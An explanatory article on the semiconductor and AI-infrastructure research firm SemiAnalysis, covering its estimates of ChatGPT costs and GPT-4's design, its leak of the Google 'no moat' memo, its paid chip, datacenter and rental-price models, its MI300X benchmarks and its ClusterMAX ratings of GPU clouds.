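# SemiAnalysis: from newsletter to institutional research firm, 2023 to 2025

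## From a one-person chip blog to a widely read newsletter, 2020 to 2023

SemiAnalysis is a San Francisco research firm that estimates how many AI chips the industry makes, where buyers install them and what they cost to run. Dylan Patel founded it in 2020 as a one-person blog about semiconductors. Over the next three years, the blog became a newsletter whose subscribers included the chief executive of Microsoft. The firm later grew to about 90 people and now also sells industry models, which are regularly updated datasets and forecasts for institutions.

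The firm studies the chain of companies behind an AI product. Foundries, near the start of the chain, manufacture chips designed by other companies; the most important is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's products include AI accelerators, chips built or adapted to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called packaging. Server makers then build the accelerators into machines, often eight to a server, and datacenters supply the space, power and cooling. Many of the buyers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Others are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. AI labs such as OpenAI,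 at the end of the chain, use the chips to train a model and then for inference, running the trained model to answer users. Buyers compare equipment by total cost of ownership (TCO), the full cost of buying, housing, powering and maintaining it over its life.

An outsider can forecast the supply chain partly because it is slow. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*, Patel said that a chip takes at least three months to come back from TSMC after an order, and five or six months to reach a working datacenter. TSMC had spare capacity that year for making chips, but not enough for packaging them with HBM. Someone who knows the packaging orders can therefore roughly estimate how many accelerators will be running half a year later.

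### Consulting, a blog and forty conferences a year

Patel began consulting on semiconductors in 2017, on the side of a job, and went full time in 2020. He told the story again in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*: after years of anonymous posting on hardware forums he put out two posts under his own name in 2020, and consulting work followed. The Substack newsletter dates from 2021. (In another interview, Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, Patel placed the start of the blog in November 2021, but SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* for 2020 already has six posts.)

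Patel's early posts covered narrow subjects. In 2020 he wrote about the transistor density of an Apple chip and a new way of applying the light-sensitive coating used in chipmaking. In 2021 he published more than forty posts, several of them on Tesla's Dojo AI chip. The Dojo posts and those on the chip designer MediaTek attracted the blog's first audience, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which summarises a profile in The Information.

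Much of the information came from trade conferences, more than 40 a year by Patel's count. At his first conference on lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, he understood 10 percent of the talks, and by his third he understood about three quarters. The papers presented there describe research and leave out what factories do today, so Patel asked other attendees. They told him which company supplied which, and roughly what a chemical cost. Such information is hard to get any other way, and readers can't easily check it.

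### What ChatGPT cost to run

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. How much hardware a workload needs had been a specialist's question, and it now bore directly on the profits of Google and Microsoft. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, offered an answer on February 9, in the week Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. They had no usage data from OpenAI. They built a cost model from assumptions and published the main ones, which makes it possible to follow the sum (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes):

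- 13 million daily users, each getting 15 responses, make 195 million responses a day.
- At 2,000 tokens per response, that is 390 billion tokens a day.
- Serving them takes 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, in 3,617 servers of eight.
- At $1 per GPU per hour, the hardware costs $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per query.

The conversion from tokens to GPUs is the least transparent step. Patel and Ahmad assumed a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), software twice as efficient as Nvidia's inference library, and GPUs that sit idle half the time. Together these assumptions imply that each GPU produces about 156 tokens per second, averaged over the day. The rest of the estimate is multiplication, so an error in the number of users, responses or tokens changes the cost by the same proportion. Patel and Ahmad said the result was consistent with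 public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked readers to challenge the inputs.

They then applied the same cost to Google. Their sources put Google at about 320,000 searches per second, which works out to 1.61 cents of revenue and 1.06 cents of cost per search. An extra 0.36 cents per search would consume about two thirds of the remaining margin, or $36 billion a year, and the added computing would require 4.1 million A100s. Patel and Ahmad called this a thought experiment and said it would never happen. According to Wallstreetcn, Patel noticed soon after the article appeared that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had subscribed.

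### From dollars to watt-hours

*The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in the journal Joule, used SemiAnalysis's count of 3,617 servers to produce a much-quoted estimate of electricity use. At 6.5 kilowatts each, the servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours for each of 195 million requests. De Vries wrote "at most" because the calculation assumes every server draws full power all day. A second estimate gave about the same result. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search, and Google had once put a search at 0.3 watt-hours, which implies about 3 watt-hours per exchange. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the chairman was talking about money rather than electricity.

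De Vries also used the Google thought experiment, but with a different search count. The commentary gives 6.9 to 8.9 watt-hours per request for AI in every search. The upper figure comes from dividing the power use of SemiAnalysis's 512,821 servers by 9 billion searches a day, but Patel and Ahmad had sized that fleet for 320,000 searches per second, or 27.6 billion a day. Their search count gives 2.9 watt-hours, the same as the ChatGPT estimate, because the Google scenario is that estimate scaled up.

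Two years later, the research institute Epoch AI redid the calculation. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), it estimates that a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, uses roughly 0.3 watt-hours. The table below compares the two calculations. The GPU time and power in the middle column are derived from the published server counts.

| | Patel and Ahmad's inputs, with de Vries's power figure | Epoch AI |
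|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per query | 2,000 | 500 |
| Parameters in use | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| GPU time per query | 12.8 seconds | about 1 second |
| Power per GPU | about 810 watts | 1,050 watts |
| Energy per query | 2.9 watt-hours | 0.3 watt-hours |

Response length explains the largest part of the tenfold gap, a factor of four. Fewer active parameters contribute a factor of 1.75, and the faster chip contributes about 1.4 after accounting for its higher power draw. Epoch AI also names the token count as the main reason. Even 500 tokens was a deliberately high guess, since responses in one large set of chatbot conversations averaged 261 tokens.

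So part of the gap comes from an error in the 2023 estimate, and part from progress in chips and models between 2023 and 2025. SemiAnalysis had found the error itself in a follow-up on cheaper ways to put language models into search, but de Vries cited only the first article. For the follow-up, SemiAnalysis counted the tokens in 84 real answers from the new Bing and got about 350 per answer. With that figure and nothing else changed, de Vries's method gives about 0.5 watt-hours.

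Epoch AI's number is also limited because it rests on guesses about an undisclosed model and applies to short text questions. A query with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, would take around 2.5 watt-hours. De Vries later used a different method to estimate AI's total power demand. *Artificial intelligence* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) started from analysts' estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, the same bottleneck Patel had described in 2023.

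### The Google memo

The SemiAnalysis piece that spread furthest outside the chip world was an internal Google document, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on May 4, 2023, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. An anonymous person had shared the document on a public server of the chat platform Discord and allowed them to republish it. They said they had verified it, and that their only edits were to change the formatting and remove internal links. They also said they disagreed with it and would give their own views in a separate piece for subscribers.

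The memo argued that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in early March. Within weeks, outsiders were adapting it on laptops for about $100 a time, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of adjustments and leaves the full model unchanged. According to the memo, Google was struggling to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters what these people did with 13 billion. It said customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, so Google should publish small models of its own.

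Readers at first had only SemiAnalysis's word that the text was real. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote the same day, in *Leaked Google document*, that the sourcing was vague but the document looked genuine. Fortune (2023) soon named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that the memo had circulated inside Google in early April. The memo's timeline runs to April 15, so the leaked text was probably a later revision. The best confirmation came in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions (*That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*). According to Wallstreetcn, Patel had checked the memo with insiders before publishing it.

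Sernau's forecast has held up less well than SemiAnalysis's judgment that the document was authentic. Open models improved enormously, and in the Sequoia Capital interview Patel judged a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family "way better" than the GPT-4 of 2023. But the closed labs also improved their models. Patel said in the same interview that most of these labs' revenue and usage came from their best models, even after price rises. This is evidence against the idea that customers would not pay.

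### GPT-4's architecture

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design. On July 10, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) described it in detail, attributing the information to "many sources", none of them named. The figures were for paying subscribers, but they leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin almost immediately. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) listed them as about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, about 13 trillion training tokens, and a training cost of around $63 million.

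The central claim was that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a model that routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. GPT-4 supposedly had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and used two at a time.

Patel and Wong explained why OpenAI would design GPT-4 to use only some of its parameters for each token. To write one token, a GPU must read from memory every parameter that the token uses. They wanted a model to keep up with the fastest human readers, at about 33 tokens per second. A dense model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have to read 33 terabytes per second. Eight H100s together can read about 27, before any overhead. Using fewer parameters per token avoids this limit. It is also consistent with the reported running cost, since GPT-4 had over ten times as many parameters as the largest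 version of GPT-3 but cost only about three times as much to run.

The hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz had said publicly in June that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. His total is nearly the same as SemiAnalysis's, but the number of experts differs. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the software library PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same and guessed that such information gets "passed around". The two totals may therefore come from one shared rumour rather than independent sources. Patel has some claim to being first. Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, promised in January, before GPT-4 came out, to say which techniques it would use, and he later told Latent Space that mixture of experts was among them.

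The exact figures remain unconfirmed. OpenAI had issued no statement when The Decoder first covered the rumours, and in 2025 Epoch AI still wrote only that GPT-4 was "reportedly" a mixture of experts. The broader argument that dense models had become too expensive to serve has held up better. By 2025 Epoch AI regarded mixture of experts as the standard design for leading models. China's DeepSeek-V3, for instance, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

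### GPU-rich and GPU-poor

In August SemiAnalysis published what was in effect a rebuttal of Sernau's memo. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) divided the field by access to hardware. The "GPU-rich" were a handful of firms with more than 20,000 A100s or H100s, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection and Meta. Nearly everyone else was "GPU-poor", including startups, open-source researchers, European efforts, and well-known companies such as Hugging Face, Databricks and Together. Patel and Nishball were scathing about the second group's efforts to squeeze models onto small GPUs and chase leaderboard scores, which they thought hardly mattered with millions of H100s about to arrive.

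SemiAnalysis wrote that Google had the most computing power of all. It forecast that Google would exceed the computation used to train GPT-4 fivefold by the end of 2023, and charted the TPUs Google was adding each quarter against a generous guess for OpenAI. Altman answered on X, "incredible google got that semianalysis guy to publish their internal marketing/recruiting chart lol". Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations that Google's upcoming Gemini AI* (2023) also includes Patel's reply that the data came from a Google supplier. That November, Patel told Latent Space that Google keeps its TPU numbers secret even from most of DeepMind, so SemiAnalysis looked at orders further down the supply chain, for example at Celestica, which assembles the machines.

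Other critics objected to the headline, "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 By 5X", rather than the chip counts. They pointed out that five times the computation does not make a model five times better, and that data and training methods matter too. The hosts of Latent Space cited the French company Mistral, which had built a good small model with less computation and better data. The labels "GPU poor" and "GPU rich" caught on anyway, and a startup handed out hats with them at an AI engineering conference that autumn.

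In the article's current version, the forecast is that Google could reach 20 times GPT-4's training computation by the end of 2024. An early copy, Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Gemini Eats The World*, has 100 times. The firm apparently lowered the figure after publication, and the free part of the article has no note about the change.

SemiAnalysis eventually reversed its view of the models themselves. In August 2026, two days after Google announced an overhaul of DeepMind's leadership, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote of DeepMind's "long term failure" in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, while reporting that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Their judgment reflected one bad week as much as three years of work. Still, the article separates Google's strength in computing from the quality of its models, as critics had asked Patel and Nishball to do in 2023.

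## Building a company around paid data models, 2023 to 2025

The articles on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google made SemiAnalysis widely known, but the newsletter brings in only a fraction of the firm's revenue. The newsletter had more than 250,000 subscribers in April 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. Most read for free, and full access costs $500 a year. If one subscriber in ten paid, the newsletter would bring in $12.5 million a year. SemiAnalysis expected total revenue of more than $100 million for 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. Most of its revenue comes from research and data sold to investment firms, startups and teams inside large technology companies, including Nvidia.

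Both revenue figures come from press reports, and Patel has not confirmed them. In the mid-2026 Sequoia interview, the host mentioned a rumour that revenue had already passed $100 million, a stronger claim than a full-year projection. Patel answered, "It's as accurate as the information is," apparently punning on The Information, which had profiled him that spring.

There is some indirect evidence on costs. According to 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, a Chinese account of another 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis was spending on AI tools at a rate of $11 million a year, up from under $100,000 the previous November. Patel said this was more than a third of the combined cost of staff and AI, so the two together cost less than $33 million a year. If revenue really is above $100 million, the firm is very profitable.

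Reported staff numbers are also inconsistent. Coconote's *Dylan Patel's Personal Journey* (2025), a set of machine-generated notes on a long interview, gives about 26 people and more than 100,000 subscribers in August 2025. Wallstreetcn reports that SemiAnalysis had 85 people in 11 countries in April 2026, and Patel told Sequoia it had 90. By these figures, the staff more than tripled in under eight months, but growth may have been slower, since the interview could be older than the notes and the 26 may leave out part-time contributors. The Chinese account also gives a 90-person team in November 2025, though that may be the 2026 headcount applied to the previous year. Built In Dublin's *SemiAnalysis*, a directory entry from August 2026, lists only 78 employees, but such directories are often out of date. SemiAnalysis says its newsletter had more than 318,000 subscribers by late 2026.

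### A president and a second website

Doug O'Laughlin, now the firm's president, previously wrote his own newsletter on semiconductor stocks, Fabricated Knowledge. *Douglas O'Laughlin*, a profile on the investment research platform Smartkarma, shows him still publishing under that name in May 2024. Stratechery's *SemiAnalysis* page lists a joint interview with Patel and O'Laughlin from November 14, 2024, about "big plans for SemiAnalysis", so he probably joined between May and November. He was president by June 13, 2025, when ChinaFile last updated his biography.

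O'Laughlin's main contribution has been Core Research, according to SemiAnalysis' *Doug O'Laughlin*. This weekly service for professional investors publishes extra notes when there is news. It covers the same industry as the newsletter but spells out which companies stand to gain or lose.

In April 2024 the firm's web address, semianalysis.com, was still the newsletter. By the summer of 2025 it was a company site with data products in its menu, as SemiAnalysis' *Archive* shows, and new articles appeared there too. They were still appearing there on September 16, 2025, when RSS Parrot's *SemiAnalysis*, an automated feed, relayed one about an xAI datacenter. On October 31, Patel announced the newsletter's return to Substack, its old platform, in a live video with Substack's chief executive, Patel and Best (2025), *Dylan Patel's SemiAnalysis is back on Substack*. The newsletter has since been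 at newsletter.semianalysis.com, and the main address is used for the company and its institutional products.

SemiAnalysis had fourteen paid data products by August 2026, by its own count, including a cost model for datacenters in orbit. A newsletter subscription includes none of them. Customers get Excel workbooks and dashboards and negotiate the price with the sales team.

### The accelerator model

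The accelerator model estimates how many AI chips each company makes, what the chips sell for and who buys them. It extends Patel's earlier method of forecasting from packaging orders. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* describes two separate counts of every chip.

The supply count gives the largest number that the industry could make. It starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry prints many chips at once. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers for some accelerator, each wafer holds 60 chips, and 80 percent of them work. That makes 480,000 processors. If the packaging plants have booked capacity for only 400,000, the other 80,000 have to wait. And if each finished accelerator needs eight stacks of HBM and the memory makers plan 2.8 million stacks, only 350,000 can ship. (These numbers are invented, but SemiAnalysis does regard HBM as the limit for most current accelerators.)

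The demand count tracks actual quarterly shipments of each product, without reference to capacity. SemiAnalysis then reconciles the two. A gap between them can be an early sign of a shortage. In the example, orders for 450,000 accelerators would leave buyers 100,000 short. Multiplying shipments by prices gives each chip company's revenue. The model also assigns the chips to more than 60 buyers and adds up each one's computing power, both the theoretical peak and the share that training runs typically achieve.

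Hyperscalers and chip companies buy the model to see how many accelerators their rivals are deploying. Investors use it to forecast the revenue of listed companies, and suppliers use it to decide how much capacity to build.

In 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model* covered nine chip designers and the years 2023 to 2027. By January 2026 SemiAnalysis had added OpenAI, Apple, Tesla and others, for a total of fifteen, but the years were the same. The current version covers 22 vendors and more than 85 products, with history from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. The number of buyers is still "over 60", as it was in 2024. Some predictions about future products have changed. In 2024 SemiAnalysis listed Google's chip code-named Ghostfish as a version of the sixth TPU generation, and now lists it as the seventh.

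The last years added to the forecasts are much less certain than the rest. On November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on accelerators, only 11 days after the previous release. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives most of the figures below. The earlier forecasts and the new one for 2028 are calculated from its percentages.

| Year | Forecast of November 2 | Forecast of November 13 | Change |
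|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | $392 billion | almost none |
| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | about $1,050 billion | about $760 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | about $1,540 billion | $923 billion | −40% |

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for the cut. Revenue growth at the leading AI labs had slowed in the third quarter, investors had become more cautious about financing datacenters, and the outcome of the US midterm elections had delayed 5.8 gigawatts of datacenter capacity. None of these reasons concerned chip production. A forecast for the next few quarters can rest on orders already placed, but a forecast for 2030 depends on how much money AI will make and who will lend against it. Most of the cut was in prices. For 2030, the forecast area of processor silicon fell by only 15 percent and the amount of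 HBM by 12 percent.

At least part of the case for the lower forecast already existed when SemiAnalysis issued the higher one. The election fell between the two releases, but the firm gave it less weight than the other two reasons, and the third quarter had ended in September.

### Datacenters and foundries

The datacenter model covers more than 5,000 sites that house the same chips. SemiAnalysis lists its sources as permits, property records, freedom-of-information requests, power data and satellite images, which it analyses partly with computer vision. The company uses these to estimate how much power each site can supply now and how much its owner plans to add. The model also separates the capacity that companies such as Microsoft and Meta build for themselves from what they lease.

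A second calculation uses the accelerator model to estimate how much power the chips will need. For example, 100,000 accelerators that each use 1.5 kilowatts, including their share of the server and network, need 150 megawatts. If cooling and other losses add 30 percent, the site must draw 195 megawatts from the grid. Comparing this demand with the buildings' capacity shows which companies are short of power, and where. The customers are investors, along with datacenter and energy companies, which have to decide where to build.

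This is the easiest of the three models for an outsider to check. Anyone can request the same permit or buy a satellite image of the same site, though doing so for 5,000 sites would be a lot of work. Forecasts are harder to check than buildings because a company can delay or cancel a project after it gets the permit.

The foundry model covers chip manufacturers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC. SemiAnalysis estimates a factory's capacity from the number of machines of each type and how many wafers each can process. It multiplies capacity by the share in use to get wafer output, then multiplies output by the average price to get revenue. The firm compares these estimates with company filings, customs data and its own research. The history goes back more than 20 years for the largest manufacturers, and the forecasts run to 2030.

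A section on TSMC breaks down wafers by customer and estimates what each generation of its manufacturing process costs. A chip designer could use this to judge how much capacity is left after Apple's orders, and an investor could use it to see how much TSMC depends on Apple. Readers can check this model against public accounts more closely than the accelerator model, because a foundry's reported revenue has to match its wafers multiplied by their price, but the accounts are much less useful for checking the split between customers.

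### What an old chip should rent for

The AI Cloud TCO Model converts these counts into financial estimates. SemiAnalysis sells it to cloud operators, investors and finance teams, who need to know whether a cluster of accelerators will earn back its cost. That depends heavily on the rental price several years ahead, when the cluster will be competing with newer chips.

Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, explained how SemiAnalysis forecasts that price, in an article mainly about its new ratings of GPU clouds. The method has three inputs: the number of each accelerator installed worldwide (from the accelerator model), the total cost of owning each one, and its throughput, meaning how much work it does. The calculation then goes as follows:

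1. Divide each accelerator's hourly cost by its throughput. This gives a cost per unit of work, such as dollars per million tokens for inference.
2. Average these costs across all accelerators, giving more weight to those with a larger installed base. The result is the market cost of compute.
3. Multiply the market cost by the throughput of one particular chip. The result is what that chip should rent for.

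An old chip therefore loses value without getting any slower. As more efficient chips make up a larger share of the installed base, the market cost of each unit of work falls, and the old chip's rent falls with it.

Patel and colleagues applied this to the H100 and the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. They estimated that the GB200's cost per token for inference was 75 percent lower than the H100's, and its cost of computation for training was 56 percent lower. They wrote that if the GB200 set the market cost, an H100 would have to rent for 65 percent less per hour. They gave the prices as $0.98 for an H100 and $2.20 for a GB200.

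These numbers don't match. A price 65 percent below $2.20 is $0.77, while $0.98 is 55 percent below. The 65 percent is close to the average of the two cost reductions, and the 55 percent is close to the reduction for training, so the article may have combined a percentage for both workloads with a price for training alone. The difference of 21 cents an hour matters to a cloud company because it comes to about $1,800 per GPU over a year of continuous rental.

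SemiAnalysis said its forecasts for the H100 had been "dead on" since April 2024, with an error of 2 to 3 percent. Prices had indeed fallen through 2024 as Nvidia produced more H100s and buyers began to plan for Blackwell. The launch of DeepSeek's models had briefly steadied prices, and even raised them for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. But Patel and colleagues expected the decline to continue in the medium to long term, and advised cloud companies to lock in long contracts while they could. They quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100.)

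H100 prices were rising by early 2026. Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that some AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at as much as $2.40 an hour. He put the cost of owning one at $1.40 an hour over five years. He said that if newer chips set the price, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, after the arrival of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The $1 figure is close to the $0.98 in the March 2025 article, and the highest-priced contracts were at 2.4 times that $1.

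The $0.98 figure only illustrated what would follow if the GB200 set the market cost, but the expectation of falling prices was a forecast, and it was wrong for early 2026.

Patel explained that the method assumes buyers can get the newer chip. If Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its latest chips, nobody would pay more for an H100 than its relative performance justified. In 2026 the new chips were scarce and the labs needed capacity immediately, so they bid for older ones as earlier rental contracts expired.

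The H100 could also produce more tokens with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, and the newer model's answers were worth more to customers. Patel concluded that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years before. The formula doesn't capture this improvement. If better models double the output of every chip, the cost per token halves and the H100's throughput doubles, so the predicted rent doesn't change. As SemiAnalysis described it, the method also doesn't include what customers would pay for the output, so it works best when there are enough chips to meet demand, as there were in 2024 and early 2025.

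Patel did not name the labs that signed these contracts, and $2.40 was the top of the range. Both the forecast and the prices that contradict it come from SemiAnalysis. To the firm's credit, Patel described the reversal in public.

The shortage may be ending. Eastmoney's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* reported on November 26, 2026, that SemiAnalysis saw signs of cooling chip prices, starting with Nvidia's. A new US export ban could leave more chips on the American market while Google and Amazon supply more of their own. In a surplus, newer chips would again limit what anyone pays for an H100.

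### Checking numbers behind a paywall

Most readers can't repeat this kind of test on the other models. Only paying institutions can see the full forecasts, and many of the inputs come from unnamed people in the supply chain. The 2 to 3 percent error is the firm's own calculation and covers one chip over about one year. A reader checking how often the firm had been wrong about Google's TPUs, for example, would need old editions of the accelerator model and the true figures, which Google keeps secret.

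Subscribers can partly check the model by comparing its shipments multiplied by its prices with the revenue that Nvidia and Broadcom report every quarter. A close match would not prove that either the shipment or the price estimates were right, because the errors would cancel out if the model had 10 percent too many chips and prices about 9 percent too low. The check therefore can't confirm the number of chips, which is often what a rival or a policymaker most wants to know.

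SemiAnalysis justifies its use of private sources by arguing that the public record is thin and that the useful information lies in the gap between what companies say and what their suppliers are doing. The firm publishes some of its reasoning, as the rental-price example shows, and in 2024 it pointed prospective customers to two reports with data from the accelerator model. Patel's own defence, in the profile that Wallstreetcn summarised, was that "every major company in the world pays for our data and reports."

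Many of SemiAnalysis's customers can check some of its data because the data is about them. Nvidia knows how many GPUs it ships, and a hyperscaler knows how much power its datacenters use. A model that was badly wrong about its own buyers would be hard to sell to them again. But customers buy the data mainly to learn about other companies, whose numbers they can't check. They also have little reason to publish the errors they find, since a correction would reveal their own figures.

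According to Wallstreetcn, a dispute between Patel and a former employee reached the courts in early 2026, and several clients called to ask how SemiAnalysis handled their confidential information. The firm planned to commission an outside report on its data handling.

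## Testing chips and rating GPU clouds, 2024 to 2026

SemiAnalysis's industry models depend on private information that most readers can't check. In 2024 it also began publishing measurements, first of chips and then of the clouds that rent them out, and it released much of the test code.

### AMD's MI300X against Nvidia

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, launched the MI300X in late 2023. It had more memory and a higher advertised speed than Nvidia's H100 and H200, and it cost less to own. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, December 22, 2024) reported on five months of testing whether those advantages held in practice.

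They first tested matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, using matrix sizes from Meta's training of Llama 70B. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

| | MI300X | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 80 GB and 141 GB |
| Advertised speed, 16-bit numbers | 1,307 | 989 |
| Measured speed, 16-bit numbers | about 620 | about 720 |
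| Measured as a share of advertised | 47% | 73% |
| Measured speed, 8-bit numbers | about 990 | about 1,280 |

The AMD figures came from software that one of AMD's principal engineers had built by hand for the test. The MI300X was even slower with the public release.

SemiAnalysis next trained four small models on a single server: a GPT with 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, a four-layer slice of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. In 16-bit training, both Nvidia chips were faster on all four than AMD's chip running its public software, and more than 2.5 times as fast on the models where AMD did worst. Across two servers, the H100 was 10 to 25 percent faster than AMD's chip.

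Patel and colleagues blamed AMD's software for most of this. For a couple of months in 2024, one basic step of training ran so slowly on the MI300X that an ordinary processor would have been faster, and nobody at AMD noticed until someone filed a bug report. AMD fixed another fault internally in May but didn't release the fix publicly until October. The hand-built package took about five hours to compile, while Nvidia's equivalent needed a single command. The MI300X was cheaper to own, but on public software it delivered less training per dollar.

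AMD asked SemiAnalysis to delay publication and include results from an unreleased development build. SemiAnalysis did so, and with that build the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on the two Llama models in 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues still told readers to go by the public release, because almost nobody installs software from an unfinished branch. That standard is sensible for a startup renting a few servers but less suitable for a company like Meta, which wrote its own low-level code to run models on the MI300X.

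In other respects the test favoured AMD. Dozens of AMD engineers had spent months fixing bugs and tuning, while Nvidia's results came from untuned public software. SemiAnalysis also gave the AMD chips larger batches of data, which raises speed but can make a model take longer to learn. Both companies saw the draft code and results before publication. SemiAnalysis found two errors in its own test code, one of them in the formula for counting operations, and reran everything. The biggest limitation was that the test measured training, while the MI300X's extra memory helps most with inference.

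Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, got in touch within hours, according to *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025). At seven the next morning SemiAnalysis engineers took her through their findings, and she and her staff questioned them for an hour and a half. By April AMD had added MI300X chips to the automated tests that check changes to PyTorch, which had previously included none. It had also started a developer-relations team and planned a cloud service for outside developers. This is SemiAnalysis's own account, and AMD had strong commercial reasons to fix its software anyway, but the claim of influence is plausible because the December article had specifically recommended the PyTorch testing.

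SemiAnalysis later described its 2024 verdict on AMD as harsher than it was. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) wrote in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that the firm had given AMD "a 0% chance" of closing the gap. The 2024 article had said AMD could become competitive in training if its leaders invested more in software and testing.

### How a cloud gets its rating

SemiAnalysis ran the AMD tests on clusters borrowed from several neoclouds, and some were easier to use than others. Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda supplied working software for scheduling jobs, for example, while TensorWave's was still in beta. ClusterMAX, which SemiAnalysis had announced in the same article, rates GPU clouds on such differences.

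Version 1.0 of the ratings covered 26 providers and appeared on March 26, 2025, in the article that also explained the rental-price forecast. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported that CoreWeave was the only provider in the top tier, Platinum. Google Cloud was in a lower tier, Bronze. CoreWeave's shares began trading two days after the ratings appeared.

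*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), published on November 6, was much larger than the first version. It reviewed 84 providers, using hands-on tests, the providers' documents and interviews with more than 140 customers. It judged each cloud on ten criteria: security, lifecycle (how easy it is to start, expand and leave), orchestration (the software that schedules jobs), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability.

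Some of the tests are simple. One measures how long it takes to install PyTorch. CoreWeave and Google Cloud took about 3.2 seconds, the median was 8.5, and one Bronze provider took 41.2. Another measures how long it takes to download a 22-gigabyte software package from Nvidia. CoreWeave finished in under 10 seconds because it keeps a local copy, Nebius and Oracle took 45 to 60, and many Bronze providers took more than four minutes. Nanos and colleagues treat slow times as warning signs of bad networking or storage, and argue that a provider that fails at these basics will almost certainly fail at a training run lasting weeks. They published no figures comparing the timings with later failures.

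Other tests find faults that a customer might never notice. For the 2.1 update, SemiAnalysis tested FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam and found its network so badly configured that the testers could see every other customer's machines. At another provider, Ori, the testers simulated a hardware failure and waited 18 hours without receiving an alert or a replacement. Comparing prices per GPU-hour would not have revealed either problem, which is probably the strongest argument for ClusterMAX.

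Version 3.0 followed on September 23, 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, covered 77 providers and moved several of the best-known ones:

| Cloud | Version 2.0, November 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum |
| Nebius | Gold | Platinum |
| Oracle | Gold | Gold |
| Google Cloud | Silver | Gold |
| Microsoft Azure | Gold | Silver |
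| Lambda | Silver | Silver |
| Crusoe | Gold | Bronze |
| Fluidstack | Gold | Unavailable |
| Providers rated Bronze or better | 37 of 84 | 19 of 77 |

The "Unavailable" category covers clouds that SemiAnalysis can't verify, for instance because they have sold all their capacity or serve only governments. Version 3.0 also added a "Participation Ribbon" below Bronze, for 15 providers that do the bare minimum.

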